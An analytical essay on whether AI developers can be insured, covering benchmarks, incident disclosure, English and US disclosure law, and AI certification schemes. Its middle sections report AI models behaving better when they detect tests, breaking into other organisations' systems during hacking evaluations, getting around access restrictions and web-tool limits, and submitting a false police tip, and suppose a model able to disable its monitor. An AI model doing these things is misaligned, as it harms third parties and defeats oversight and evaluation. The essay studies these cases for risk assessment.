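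Many scores are also too close together to be useful. Risk & Insurance's *Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (2026) cites two examples from Gallagher Re's report: Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 95% on a test of advanced science, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored about 98% on a programming test. Developers increasingly train models on benchmark material, which raises scores without making models more reliable. If they all train for the same tests, their models may become more alike and fail in the same ways. No fixed test can cover everything users will type.

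Gallagher Re's second complaint is about access. In an introduction to the report, Pocock describes Mythos as the start of a new category of model that the developer deliberately withholds from the people insurers rely on to evaluate it. Rosanes quotes Pocock's conclusion: "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced".

I think this goes a little too far. Insurers often cover things they cannot test, and charge extra for the uncertainty. Restricting a model to vetted users should also reduce the number of claims from misuse. Some outsiders do have access to Mythos. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested its hacking ability and found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was already publicly available, did about as well. An underwriter could therefore learn something about the danger of such models by testing GPT-5.5, though not how often Mythos itself goes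 wrong.

But Gallagher Re's Pocock is right to warn that insurers who can't tell models apart may treat a developer's size and brand as signs of safety, much as cyber insurers fell back on revenue. A famous developer would then get a good price regardless of how careful it was.

### Why honest data can still mislead

None of this requires a developer to lie. Even a developer that publishes everything it finds can give an insurer the wrong number.

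Some models recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic had tested earlier models with scenarios meant to tempt them into blackmail, attempted murder or framing someone for a financial crime. It chose not to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model often remarked that the scenarios looked like tests. In a passage reproduced by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, Anthropic says it does not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real situation of this kind. Leaving them out was probably the honest choice, but it leaves insurers without a figure for some of the worst behaviour.

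Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model, also behaved somewhat better when it suspected it was being tested, according to the news site of Upstox, an Indian brokerage. Anthropic replied that it had still learned about important problems, because it also examined the model's internal workings and watched its behaviour in pilot projects.

The size of the error depends on how often the model recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real situations but in only 0.1% of the situations it takes for tests, and it recognises 90% of tests. The developer will measure:

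0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 1% = 0.19%

The true rate is about five times as high. More tests would make the developer's estimate more precise but would not correct this error.

Tests can also miss things a model can do. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards and makes it write working malware. A tester who tries 100 different prompts has less than a 10% chance of finding one that works, so the tester will probably be able to report truthfully that every attempt failed. Criminals who try 10,000 prompts will almost certainly find one that works.

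Finally, developers may discover incidents late. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. An outside partner built the tests and told the models that they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake gave them access. Anthropic found the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts of model activity.

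Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search missed some transcripts. The company noticed them in August while gathering material to share with the evaluator METR, and they contained a fourth break-in, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan picked out and found nothing else as serious.

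An insurer that renewed Anthropic's cover on July 1 would not have known about any of the four cases, though one was already at least five months old. The wider search is reassuring, but Anthropic used its own model to judge its models' conduct, so the review could have the same blind spots. It is also telling that the fourth case came to light when the company was preparing records for an outsider.

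In October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), a report that sorts less serious cases into four kinds. Claude had used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get past limits on its web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but without the names an underwriter cannot ask the organisations whether they agree that the impact was minimal.

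In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it submitted a tip on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, but the page gave no description. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

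Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Bot Mutiny reports that detecting and reporting the tip took two months, and that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

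The tip seems to have done no harm, and no insurer would have paid a claim for it. But it shows why a record without losses may be misleading. The police had the false tip in their files for 81 days and did not know that an AI model had sent it. If detectives had pursued an innocent person because of it, that person would not have known whom to sue.

Outside testers can sometimes produce figures closer to the failure rate that insurers want. The UK's AI Security Institute counted 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet in 122 test runs, according to Digital Trends' *AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI were caught breaking the rules again*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. An insurer could not use these figures directly to set a premium because, according to Anthropic, hacking tests normally run without the safeguards that protect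 released models. The figures also don't measure how much each action would cost.

### Berliner's nine criteria

Insurers have a checklist for deciding whether a new risk is insurable. The actuary Baruch Berliner proposed it more than four decades ago, and Jia and colleagues applied it to generative AI for the Geneva Association.

| Group | What the insurer needs | Difficulty with generative AI |
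|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Losses that occur at random | Failures are hard to predict or check for randomness |
| Actuarial | A largest possible loss it can bear | One fault could disrupt many services |
| Actuarial | A moderate average loss | Fines and damage to reputation could be large |
| Actuarial | Losses frequent enough to measure | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
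| Actuarial | Little gap between what it knows and what the customer knows | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how businesses manage them |
| Market | Premiums that cover the risk but remain affordable | Uncertainty raises the price, especially for small firms |
| Market | Limits that customers will accept | Insurers hesitate to offer high ones |
| Societal | Cover that fits public policy | Some AI content is harmful or biased |
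| Societal | Cover that the law allows | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

Jia and colleagues score each criterion green, yellow or red, and identify three as the main obstacles: the largest possible loss, the average loss, and the gap in information. CSIS relies on this assessment but summarises it inconsistently. It first says that generative AI fails three criteria and is under strain on five more, but later says it is under strain on six. It also lists loss frequency as one of the three failures, instead of average loss.

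If the main problem were that losses are too rare to measure, insurers could expect time to solve it, and Jia and colleagues do expect enough losses to measure in the medium term. But better measurement will not reduce a high average loss. The Actuary Magazine's *Insights* also expects a significant average loss per incident, and notes that insurers have little past data to model it with.

Neither count deserves much weight, since Jia and colleagues call their scores subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. They also assessed businesses' use of generative AI rather than the developers of the most powerful models, who probably face a larger maximum loss.

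CSIS considers the information gap the most fundamental failure and argues that every other failure becomes easier to fix once insurers close it. That seems right for prices and limits, but even an insurer that understood a model perfectly could not pay for a loss larger than its capital. Jia and colleagues suggest that insurers could narrow the information gap by requiring audits, outside certificates and reporting in their policies.

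### Cheap tests and incident reports

Trout is more hopeful, and expects insurers to adjust their prices and requirements as they learn how likely and how severe a risk is. Trout also notes that live AI systems are cheap to attack. If an insurer can produce thousands of failures in an afternoon, it need not wait decades for claims.

Independent tests cost little to run. Gallagher Re reports that one broad set, the Intelligence Index from the independent firm Artificial Analysis, cost just under $5,000 to run on Claude Opus 4.6. The yearly premium on OpenAI's $300 million of cover, at Trout's upper estimate, would pay for 6,000 such runs.

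Cheap tests also let an insurer run enough trials to estimate how often a model fails. If it runs 10,000 realistic trials and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than about 0.03% of cases. That may be all the insurer needs for a chatbot that answers questions about deliveries. But a popular model might handle a billion requests a year, and a failure rate of 0.03% would allow 300,000 failures. If one of those could cause a catastrophe, the insurer has learned very little about the risk it most needs to price. Trout's reply is therefore strongest for small, frequent accidents, but Trout's case for insurance rests mainly on rare and very large ones.

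Reporting laws could supply some of the missing data. Schwarcz and Wolff praise California's SB 53 for this reason. They argue that the United States could have had mandatory cyberattack reporting twenty years earlier if regulators had not assumed that insurers and other companies would collect the data themselves.

So far the law gives insurers little information about incidents. California's SB 53 is aimed at catastrophes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage, so a false police tip that nobody acted on would probably not count. Developers have 15 days from discovering a serious incident to report it, so one that took seven months to notice a break-in could still report it on time. The reports go to the state's emergency services office, which will publish only anonymous summaries, starting in 2027. Underwriters will therefore learn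 roughly how many serious incidents there were, but not which developers to charge more. The EU's AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents, but to the European Commission's AI Office, not insurers.

CSIS proposes a national database of AI incidents at NIST, the American standards agency, modeled on the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects confidential reports of errors and near misses from pilots and others. CSIS calls this the cheapest of its four recommendations and the one the others depend on, because insurers need data on frequency and severity before they can price coverage.

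A confidential database would probably record many small failures that companies now don't disclose, and insurers could learn from it what kinds of failure to ask about. It would be less useful for setting prices, because people choose what to report, and a developer with many reports may have more honest staff rather than more failures. Insurers would also need to know how much people use each model, because 50 incidents in a million tasks and 50 in a billion are very different risks. NIST could ask developers to report usage along with incidents, and to state both when each incident happened and when they found it.

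## The legal duty to tell the insurer the truth

An AI developer could decide for itself what to report to a confidential incident database, but it has less freedom when it applies for insurance. A business that misleads an insurer, even by mistake, can lose its cover. In some places it can also lose cover by keeping quiet about something the insurer never asked about.

The law requires less disclosure in most other deals between businesses. A company that sells a used machine must not lie about it, but it usually doesn't have to point out the faults, because the buyer can inspect the machine. An insurer usually can't inspect a risk so easily.

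### Carter v Boehm and utmost good faith

The classic English case is Carter v Boehm, from 1766. Carter was the governor of Fort Marlborough, a British post on Sumatra, and had bought insurance against its capture by a foreign enemy. The French captured it, and Boehm, the insurer, refused to pay because Carter had not mentioned how weak the fort was or how likely the French were to attack.

Lord Mansfield, the judge, reasoned that the insurer has to trust the applicant because usually only the applicant knows the facts that determine the risk. IRMI's *Rescission in California* quotes the resulting rule that neither side may draw the other into a bargain "by concealing what he privately knows". Lawyers call this the duty of utmost good faith.

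But Carter won. Fenchurch Law's *The Good, the Bad & the Ugly* explains that the war with France was public knowledge, so Boehm knew or ought to have known about the danger. Mansfield added that an insurer who notices a gap in what the applicant says should object before signing rather than wait for a claim. Pearson, in *Carter v Boehm*, points out that the policy was far from standard, which makes it an odd source for a rule that came to govern ordinary business insurance.

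English law later became much harsher on applicants than Mansfield had been on Carter. According to i-law's *Insurance Law*, an insurer could avoid a policy (the English term for rescinding it, or cancelling it from the start) even if the applicant had left something out innocently. Avoidance was also the only remedy, so a business that forgot to mention a fact that would have raised its premium by 5% could lose a claim for its whole factory.

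### The UK's duty of fair presentation

Parliament softened the rule for businesses in the *Insurance Act 2015*. Before the contract begins, a business must now give the insurer a *fair presentation* of the risk. It has to disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know, or at least enough to alert a prudent insurer that it should ask further questions. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer's decision whether to take the risk and on what terms.

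The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible, so a developer could not comply by handing over millions of transcripts of model activity without comment. Statements of fact must be substantially correct, while statements of belief only have to be sincere. For example, a developer's claim that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests must be about right, but if it writes that it expects its next model to be safer, it only has to believe that.

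The Act treats a company as knowing what its senior managers and the people who arrange its insurance know. An engineer's discovery that a filter fails is not part of that knowledge unless the engineer belongs to one of these groups. But the company also ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the available information would reveal, including information held outside the company, for example by an evaluator that tested the model. A senior manager who suspects a problem and deliberately avoids confirming it counts as knowing about it.

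Unless the insurer asks, the business need not mention facts that reduce the risk, facts the insurer already knows, common knowledge, or facts an insurer in that field could be expected to know. A developer's published system card might well fall into the last group if the insurer specialises in AI.

If the business breaks its duty, the insurer must first prove that, without the breach, it would have refused the cover or offered different terms. *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, a schedule to the Act, then sets graded consequences.

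| The breach | What the insurer may do |
|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Avoid the policy, refuse all claims and keep the premium |
| Neither, but the insurer would have refused the cover | Avoid the policy and refuse all claims, but return the premium |
| Neither, and the insurer would have set other terms | Apply those terms as if they had been in the policy from the start |
| Neither, and the insurer would have charged more | Reduce each claim in proportion to the missing premium |

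The formula for the reduction is:

share of the claim paid = premium charged ÷ premium the insurer would have charged

Suppose an insurer charged a developer £1 million for cover but would have charged £4 million if it had known about a test result. The developer paid a quarter of the higher premium, so the insurer pays a quarter of the claim. On a claim of £20 million, the insurer pays £5 million and the developer must cover the other £15 million.

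An insurer can combine the last two remedies. If it would also have insisted on a £4 million deductible, it subtracts that from the £20 million and then pays a quarter of the remaining £16 million, which is £4 million.

### New York and California

Barnes & Thornburg's *Tell All* recounts that in 1928 the Supreme Court described insurance as traditionally a contract of utmost good faith, under which applicants had to volunteer every material fact they knew. Insurers have since come to rely on detailed application forms. States write most American insurance law, and many now leave it largely to the insurer to ask about material facts.

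New York is one of them. The New York State Senate's *Representations by the insured* reproduces the state's statute, which covers false statements of past or present fact that an applicant makes before or when the contract begins. An applicant who says nothing about a subject the insurer didn't raise is therefore usually safe, unless the silence amounts to fraud.

An insurer can rescind a policy only if the false statement was material. In New York, a false statement is material if the insurer would have refused to make "such contract" had it known the truth. *Arch Specialty Insurance Company v Kam Cheung Construction, Inc* held that this test is met even if the insurer would have offered the policy at a higher premium. The insurer can then rescind the whole policy, so with the numbers above, a New York insurer would pay nothing after an honest mistake, while an English insurer would pay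 £5 million.

A New York court has said that an insurer can rescind a policy over a material misstatement even if the applicant made it innocently. Insurance Journal's *New York Insured's Lies About Pool Voided Coverage for Apartment Building Fire* (2022) describes the case, in which a landlord had not told an insurer about a swimming pool. The insurer could rescind the policy after a fire because its written guidelines ruled out properties with pools, even though a pool adds little fire risk. However, the New York law firm Meyer Suozzi points out that the statute does not specify what an insurer must prove when it alleges that an applicant got the policy by fraud.

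California law requires applicants to volunteer more. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes*, each side must in good faith tell the other all the material facts it knows that the other has no means of finding out. If an applicant conceals such a fact, even unintentionally, the insurer can rescind the policy. IRMI explains that the code descends from Mansfield's rule, and the code keeps some of his exceptions. For instance, an applicant need not mention what the insurer already knows unless the insurer asks, as Justia's *2010 California Code* (2010) shows.

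The California duty is narrower than the English one because it covers facts the applicant knows, and the code does not expressly require the applicant to search for others.

### Travelers v International Control Services

In March 2022, International Control Services, an Illinois electronics manufacturer with about 150 employees, applied to Travelers for cyber insurance. The form asked whether the company required multi-factor authentication for administrators and other privileged users. Its president answered yes, as Barton's *Cyber Insurance Rescission and Damages Exposure* (2023) recounts.

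Travelers issued a $1 million policy in April. In May a ransomware attack hit the policyholder, apparently its second in two years, according to Reed Smith (2022). *Cyber Insurers Clamp Down on Clients' Self-Attestations* (Lawton, 2022) reports that investigators found multi-factor authentication was not in place.

Travelers refused to pay and sued on July 6 to rescind the policy. It argued that it would never have sold the policy if it had known the truth, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). Seven weeks later the manufacturer agreed to this, and the two companies asked the court to declare the policy void from its inception, with no cover for "any person or entity" (Insurance Journal, 2022).

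Because the manufacturer agreed to this, no judge had to decide whether the answer was false or material, so the case has little value as a precedent. In *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully*, the broker Lockton still expected the case to make an impression on companies that buy cyber insurance. It probably made some of them read the form more carefully, but Travelers seems to have relied on the president's answer until after the attack.

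### Columbia Casualty v Cottage Health

The second dispute was longer and more complicated. Cottage Health, which runs hospitals in southern California, bought a cyber policy from Columbia Casualty that began on October 1, 2013. A week later, according to a lawsuit by patients, the records of about 32,500 people became accessible to anyone on the internet and stayed that way until December.

According to Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), Cottage had answered yes on a self-assessment form when asked whether it replaced factory default settings, installed security updates within 30 days, and reviewed its risks at least once a year. Columbia alleged that a server had allowed anonymous access since Cottage installed its operating system. It also alleged that some of the software was so old that updates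 no longer existed, and that Cottage reviewed its security policies once every three years.

Columbia argued that it could rescind the policy for misrepresentation because the answers were false. Its second argument did not depend on whether the answers were false when Cottage gave them. The policy excluded any loss that involved a failure to "continuously implement" the precautions in the application, and Cottage had also promised to maintain them as a condition of cover.

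Unlike Travelers, Columbia had already paid, on the understanding that it could later demand the money back from Cottage. It put $4.125 million towards the settlement with the patients, more than $860,000 towards the breach response and more than $168,000 towards legal defence, or over $5.1 million in total.

A federal court dismissed Columbia's first lawsuit in July 2015 because the policy required mediation or arbitration before a lawsuit. The court did not rule on the exclusion (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again in May. Cottage brought its own case in a California state court (Trellis, 2016). A federal judge paused Columbia's second suit, and Columbia appealed. In July 2017, Cottage asked the appeals court to leave the pause in place (Sistrunk, 2017, *Cyberattack Coverage Case Rightly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*).

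Law360's *4 Key Cybersecurity Insurance Cases To Watch* (2017) reported that the state case was expected to reach trial that autumn. No court seems to have published a ruling on the exclusion or on whether Columbia could rescind the policy.

It was a regulator that eventually made Cottage improve its security. In 2015, the year Columbia first sued, Cottage exposed another 4,596 patients' records for nearly two weeks. In November 2017 it settled with the state's attorney general, agreeing to pay $2 million and upgrade its security, according to Advisen.

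### Four applications by an AI developer

Suppose a developer pays £1 million for £20 million of cover against harm its model does to other people. The insurer would have charged £4 million if it had known the whole truth. The outcome depends on what the developer got wrong and which law governs the policy.

A developer might answer yes when the form asks whether a filter screens every request for help with malware, even though its engineers have switched the filter off for large business customers. In New York and California, the insurer can rescind the policy even if the developer didn't know the answer was false. In England, it can rescind only if the developer lied or was reckless, or if the insurer would otherwise have refused cover altogether. If none of these applies, the insurer pays a quarter of each claim. The insurer can use the false answer even when the claim has nothing to do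 with malware, such as one for an injury caused by the model's bad medical advice, just as the New York insurer used the swimming pool.

**A true but selective report.** The developer submits results from a test in which the model refused all 500 requests for malware. It leaves out another 500 requests in other languages, 60 of which succeeded. Every sentence in the report is true, but the failure rate across both sets is 6%. In England, this is not a fair presentation, because a prudent insurer would want the missing results and the developer could easily find them. In California, the omission is concealment if the developer knew about those results. In New York, the insurer would have to convince a court that the report as a whole was a false statement. Its case would be much easier if it had asked for the results of every test.

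Suppose that three weeks before a developer applies for insurance, its testers find that its model can switch off the software that monitors it. The insurer's form has no question about monitoring, and the developer doesn't mention the result. In England, the developer has broken its duty unless the insurer waived the information. It has probably also broken its duty in California, since an insurer has no way to learn about an unpublished test. In New York, it is probably safe unless the insurer can prove fraud. If nobody but the testers knew about the result, an English insurer could still argue that a reasonable search would have found it. A Californian insurer would have to argue that the testers' knowledge counts as the company's.

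**The model changes after the policy begins.** Everything in the application is true and complete, but four months later the developer releases a much more capable model. None of the three laws requires the developer to tell the insurer, because the duty to disclose applies before the contract begins. Cottage's application form likewise required it to report material changes only until Columbia issued the policy.

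Under English law, the duty returns if the developer asks the insurer to change the policy, for instance to add the new model, but the duty then covers only the changes in risk. If the developer lies then, the insurer can end the policy from the date of the change, but it still has to pay for harm from the first four months. The full duty returns when the developer renews the policy, by which time the model may have been in use for eight months.

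### Does the threat of rescission keep applicants honest?

The duty to tell the truth doesn't always make lying unprofitable, because the insurer has to catch the lie. Suppose a developer has a 20% chance each year of a £20 million claim, so an insurer that knew this would charge £4 million, ignoring expenses, and that hiding the danger saves the developer £3 million in premium. If the insurer always discovers the lie after a claim, the developer has a 20% chance of losing the £20 million payout. That is an average loss of £4 million, so lying costs more than it saves. But if the insurer discovers the lie only half the time, the average loss is £2 million and lying is profitable. The insurer would have to catch more than three-quarters of lies to make honesty cheaper.

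The English rule is more lenient on carelessness. A developer that never searched its records properly also saves £3 million. If the insurer always finds out, the developer has a 20% chance of losing £15 million, an average loss of £3 million, so it breaks even. If the insurer sometimes fails to notice, the careless developer does better on average than one that searched thoroughly and paid the full premium.

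Some businesses weaken the penalty further by agreement. Airmic, an association of British risk managers, offers its members a sample clause that lets a business pay the missing premium after a claim instead of accepting a smaller payout. In the example, the developer would pay another £3 million and collect the full £20 million. It would pay the full premium only if it made a claim and the insurer found the omission.

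These figures leave out the damage to a liar's reputation and the risk of prosecution, which may deter a well-known developer more than losing the cover. Losing a £20 million policy would also be much more serious for a start-up than for a developer with billions in cash.

Insurers usually rescind a policy or refuse to pay too late to prevent harm. Travelers and Columbia both sued after the damage had occurred, and Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* describes this pattern in cyber insurance.

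The insurer must then prove what it would have done had it known the truth. New York courts have allowed insurers to do this with underwriting manuals and rules for similar risks. One insurer could do so easily because it had a written rule against swimming pools. An AI insurer may have no rule for a model that fails 6% of malware tests, because nobody knows how much that should add to the premium. The developer can then reply that the result would have made no difference. Insurers that understand less about AI therefore find it harder to rescind a policy over an undisclosed test.

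To keep the premium as well, an English insurer must prove that the breach was deliberate or reckless. It therefore has to find out what particular managers knew, using records that the developer holds and that its lawyers may try to keep confidential.

A duty to disclose known flaws can also discourage a developer from testing for them. Suppose a £100,000 test has an even chance of revealing a flaw that would raise the developer's premium by £3 million. Counting only the price of the test and the higher premium, testing costs the developer £1.6 million on average. Without the test, it has nothing to disclose. The English rules on reasonable searches and deliberate ignorance help, but they apply to information that already exists or that a manager already suspects, and they don't clearly oblige anyone to run a new test.

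Even when the information already exists, it can be hard to say how thorough a search must be. Anthropic's first search of its transcripts, for example, missed the January break-in that it noticed in August. If a developer in that position had renewed a policy under English law in July, a court would have to decide whether a reasonable search would have found the break-in. Under the California code, the developer could argue that it didn't know about the break-in.

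Finally, the law gives little help to an insurer that asks no questions. Mansfield had no sympathy for such an insurer, and New York law gives it almost no protection when an applicant stays silent. According to the official notes to the *Insurance Act 2015*, the Act requires insurers to play a more active role and ask questions in some circumstances. A good application form for AI developers would therefore ask about every test of a certain kind, including unpublished ones, and about any safeguard that is off for some users. These questions would take little effort to add. With them on the form, the selective report would be a false answer, and the missing result probably would be too.

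### Who bears the loss when an insurer rescinds

Rescission also leaves victims with less money if the developer can't pay them in full. When Travelers and its customer agreed that the policy would cover nobody, they also ruled out payment under it for anyone else the attack had harmed. If a start-up owes its victims £20 million and has £3 million of its own, valid cover would pay them in full. They would get £8 million if the insurer paid a quarter of the claim, and £3 million if it rescinded the policy.

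*Proportionate reduction remedies in EL/PL claims*, by the law firm Kennedys, discusses how insurers can make proportionate reductions in claims by injured workers and members of the public. Its examples of what a business might innocently forget to mention include earlier claims and directors whose previous companies went bankrupt, omissions in which the victims had no part.

An insurer can instead pay the victims in full and then recover the money from its customer. Columbia did roughly this at Cottage Health, where the patients got their settlement before the insurer and the hospitals had resolved who should pay. Many governments that require car insurance already limit the defences insurers can use against accident victims. A law requiring AI developers to buy insurance could do the same. In the example, the insurer would pay the victims £20 million and demand £15 million back from the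 start-up, but it would recover £3 million at most.

This would raise premiums, and some insurers would refuse to cover developers that couldn't repay them. But it would also give insurers a reason to verify an application before accepting it, since discovering a lie later would save them very little.

### Notice, warranties and audits

Insurers can write other duties into the policy to cover what the general law leaves out. Most obviously, a policy could require the developer to tell the insurer within ten days when it releases a new model, switches off a safeguard or learns of a serious incident. The insurer would also need a right to respond, for example by raising the premium or excluding the new model until it has looked at the evidence, because otherwise it would have to keep covering a greater risk at the original premium.

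The duty to report changes has to be worded specifically. Developers change their systems constantly, and reporting every change would overwhelm the insurer. A vague duty to report "material" changes would lead to the same arguments about materiality as before, so a list of named events would work better.

Having to notify the insurer of flaws can also discourage developers from looking for them if doing so always raises the premium. An insurer could promise that, until renewal, it won't raise the premium over any flaw that the developer finds itself, reports promptly and fixes by an agreed date. The insurer would collect less in premiums, but it would hear about more flaws while there was still time to act on them.

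A *warranty* is a promise in the policy that something is true or will stay true, such as that the malware filter is on for all users. It lasts as long as the policy, so it still applies if the developer changes the model. The insurer also doesn't have to argue about what it would have charged had it known the truth. English courts used to hold that any breach of a warranty ended the insurer's liability, as Marsh's *The Insurance Act 2015* explains. Under the 2015 Act, a breach generally only suspends the cover until the business puts it right. The insurer also can't refuse a claim because of a breach that could not have made the loss more likely.

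That is a sensible rule for AI. A claim from June should not fail because the filter was off for two days in March. Every developer's safeguards fail occasionally, so under the strict version a business would expect its insurer to refuse most claims and would have little reason to buy the policy.

Columbia's exclusion shows how hard it is to write a good warranty. It could have let Columbia refuse to pay over any lapse in the promised precautions. Joshua Gold, a lawyer who represents policyholders, told Law360 that a security measure that was sound 18 months earlier may be out of date. A developer that promised to keep a particular filter might therefore have to keep an outdated one. Columbia's policy partly dealt with this by letting Cottage replace a precaution with one at least as effective. It also made an exception for employees who bypassed a precaution without permission. Both exceptions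 would suit AI developers, although somebody would have to test whether a new filter was as effective as the old one.

A warranty still depends on someone noticing the breach. An insurer could reserve the right to inspect the developer's records during the policy, including logs of when each safeguard was on and the full list of tests behind any report the insurer received. In the calculation above, lying no longer benefited the developer once the insurer caught more than three-quarters of lies. An insurer that looks only after a claim may never catch that many, but regular inspections could, and they could reveal a missing safeguard before anyone was hurt.

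Audit rights have limits too. Developers will resist giving an insurer access to trade secrets, and the largest developers can refuse the policy. An inspector who reads the records can find a test that the developer ran and left out of its application, but not a flaw that the developer never tested for.

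## Testing and certification that do not depend on the developer

An insurer needs evidence from a source other than the developer to find a flaw the developer never tested for. It can test a product before covering it, rely on a certificate, monitor the product while the policy runs, or pool claims data with other insurers.

### Testing before cover

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) suggests two main kinds of test for setting a price. In a performance evaluation, testers run the product on realistic tasks and count the failures. In red teaming, they attack the product to find out how bad a failure could get.

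Suppose an insurer tests a bank's customer-service agent in 20,000 realistic conversations, and the agent wrongly promises a refund in 10 of them, a failure rate of 0.05%. If the agent handles 400,000 conversations a year and each false promise costs $150, the expected loss is $30,000 a year. The insurer's red team might also trick the agent into revealing 5,000 customers' records. The insurer would then know that a large claim is possible, but it would still have to guess how often criminals will try the same trick.

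Such tests measure the current product, while claims records describe older ones. They can also reveal differences between developers. Trout and colleagues cite a study in which researchers tried to extract copyrighted texts from several companies' leading models. The models were about equally capable, but the results varied dramatically, apparently because some companies had better safeguards. An insurer could run a test like this on any public model without asking the developer.

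Deeper tests require the applicant's cooperation. Trout and colleagues recommend meaningfully lower premiums for applicants who give testers more access.

### What four AI insurance schemes check

AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents, which are systems that act with little supervision, for example by issuing refunds. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), Trout's employer, launched it in 2025. Zeltser explains in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that it has more than 50 requirements. An outside auditor collects evidence and writes a report every year, while AIUC tests the agent every quarter and issues the certificate. Sensiba, one of the auditors, says that auditors review the product's code, settings and logs, and that the agent is tested with thousands of hostile prompts.

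AIUC then arranges insurance, and Insurance Journal reports that the price and availability of coverage depend on the audit. One customer, the voice AI company ElevenLabs, has a policy that covers leaked data and financial losses from invented answers, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026).

Armilla includes a certification of the customer's AI system with each policy. Armilla AI (2026) calls the certification independent but does not say who carries it out.

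Munich Re has sold aiSure insurance since 2018. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, Munich Re's staff first examine how the customer developed the model, looking for problems such as unrepresentative training data. They then use the model's past performance to estimate how often it will fall short. The Royal Gazette reports that a version sold by the insurer Mosaic pays when a system misses an accuracy target that the system's seller and its customer agreed in advance.

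For example, a seller might guarantee that its tool reads 98% of invoices correctly. If the tool reads only 96.5% of 200,000 invoices correctly, it makes 3,000 more errors than the guarantee allows. At $40 an error, the insurer pays $120,000, and nobody has to prove that the seller was negligent.

Testudo uses litigation data to monitor AI risks, according to Insurance Times. Court records don't come from the developer, and they show which uses of AI get companies sued. But they appear only after someone has been harmed. Atrium, one of the insurers behind Testudo's product, also mentions risk scoring but doesn't mention testing customers' models.

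| | AIUC | Armilla | aiSure | Testudo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Tests of the agent, plus an audit of its code and safeguards | Certification of the AI system | The model's development and past performance | Lawsuits and a risk score |
| Who gathers it | AIUC and an auditor | Not stated | Munich Re, presumably with the customer's data | Testudo |
| What triggers payment | Losses when an agent fails | Claims or investigations over errors, leaks or damage | A missed performance target, or a lawsuit under some policies | Outsiders' claims over AI output |
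| Highest advertised limit | $50 million | $25 million | €15 million through Mosaic | $9.25 million |
| Does it examine the underlying model? | No, only the application | Apparently only the application | Yes, at least if the customer built it | No |

In each case, the business that wants cover pays for the checks, through either the premium or a separate fee.

Munich Re comes closest to examining a model itself, but it describes its aiSure insurance as suited to frequent, small losses. The AIUC-1 standard has no requirements for the companies that supply the underlying model. An insurer can therefore learn about an agent's filters and permissions from the certificate for an agent built on Claude, but very little about how Anthropic trained Claude. If Anthropic replaced the model the day after a test, AIUC might not test the agent again for three months.

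Trout and colleagues describe a trade-off between AIUC-1 and older standards. To deal with invented answers, AIUC-1 prescribes particular safeguards and requires the agent to pass tests. ISO 42001, a broader international standard, only requires a company to define and document its own way of checking the system. AIUC-1 therefore gives more concrete guidance, but it is more burdensome and less flexible, and ISO 42001 suits more kinds of system. They disclose in a footnote that AIUC employs three of them.

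### A certifier that also arranges the insurance

AIUC writes the standard, accredits the auditors, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that they have a reason to be strict, because losses on certified agents would directly cost AIUC money.

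A certifier that also sells insurance has less reason to fail a risky agent when other insurers pay most of the claims. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports that other insurers back AIUC's policies. In a hypothetical case, a certifier earns a $100,000 commission on a $500,000 premium and bears 5% of any loss. If the agent has a 4% chance of causing a $25 million claim, the expected loss is $1 million. The certifier's share of that is $50,000, so it gains $50,000 on average by passing the agent, while its backers receive $400,000 and expect to pay $950,000. The certifier would lose money on average only if it bore more than 10% of losses. A real certifier would also worry that its backers might leave after a large claim.

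AIUC does better on the other tests of independence because it has the skill to attack an agent and gathers its own information instead of relying on a questionnaire. But the applicant chooses the auditor and decides which agent to submit. The Cloud Security Alliance says AIUC's team helps applicants fix gaps before certification, so AIUC partly grades the results of its own advice. This probably makes the products safer, but it also makes a failing grade more awkward. AIUC's power over a seller depends on whether the seller's customers insist on a certificate.

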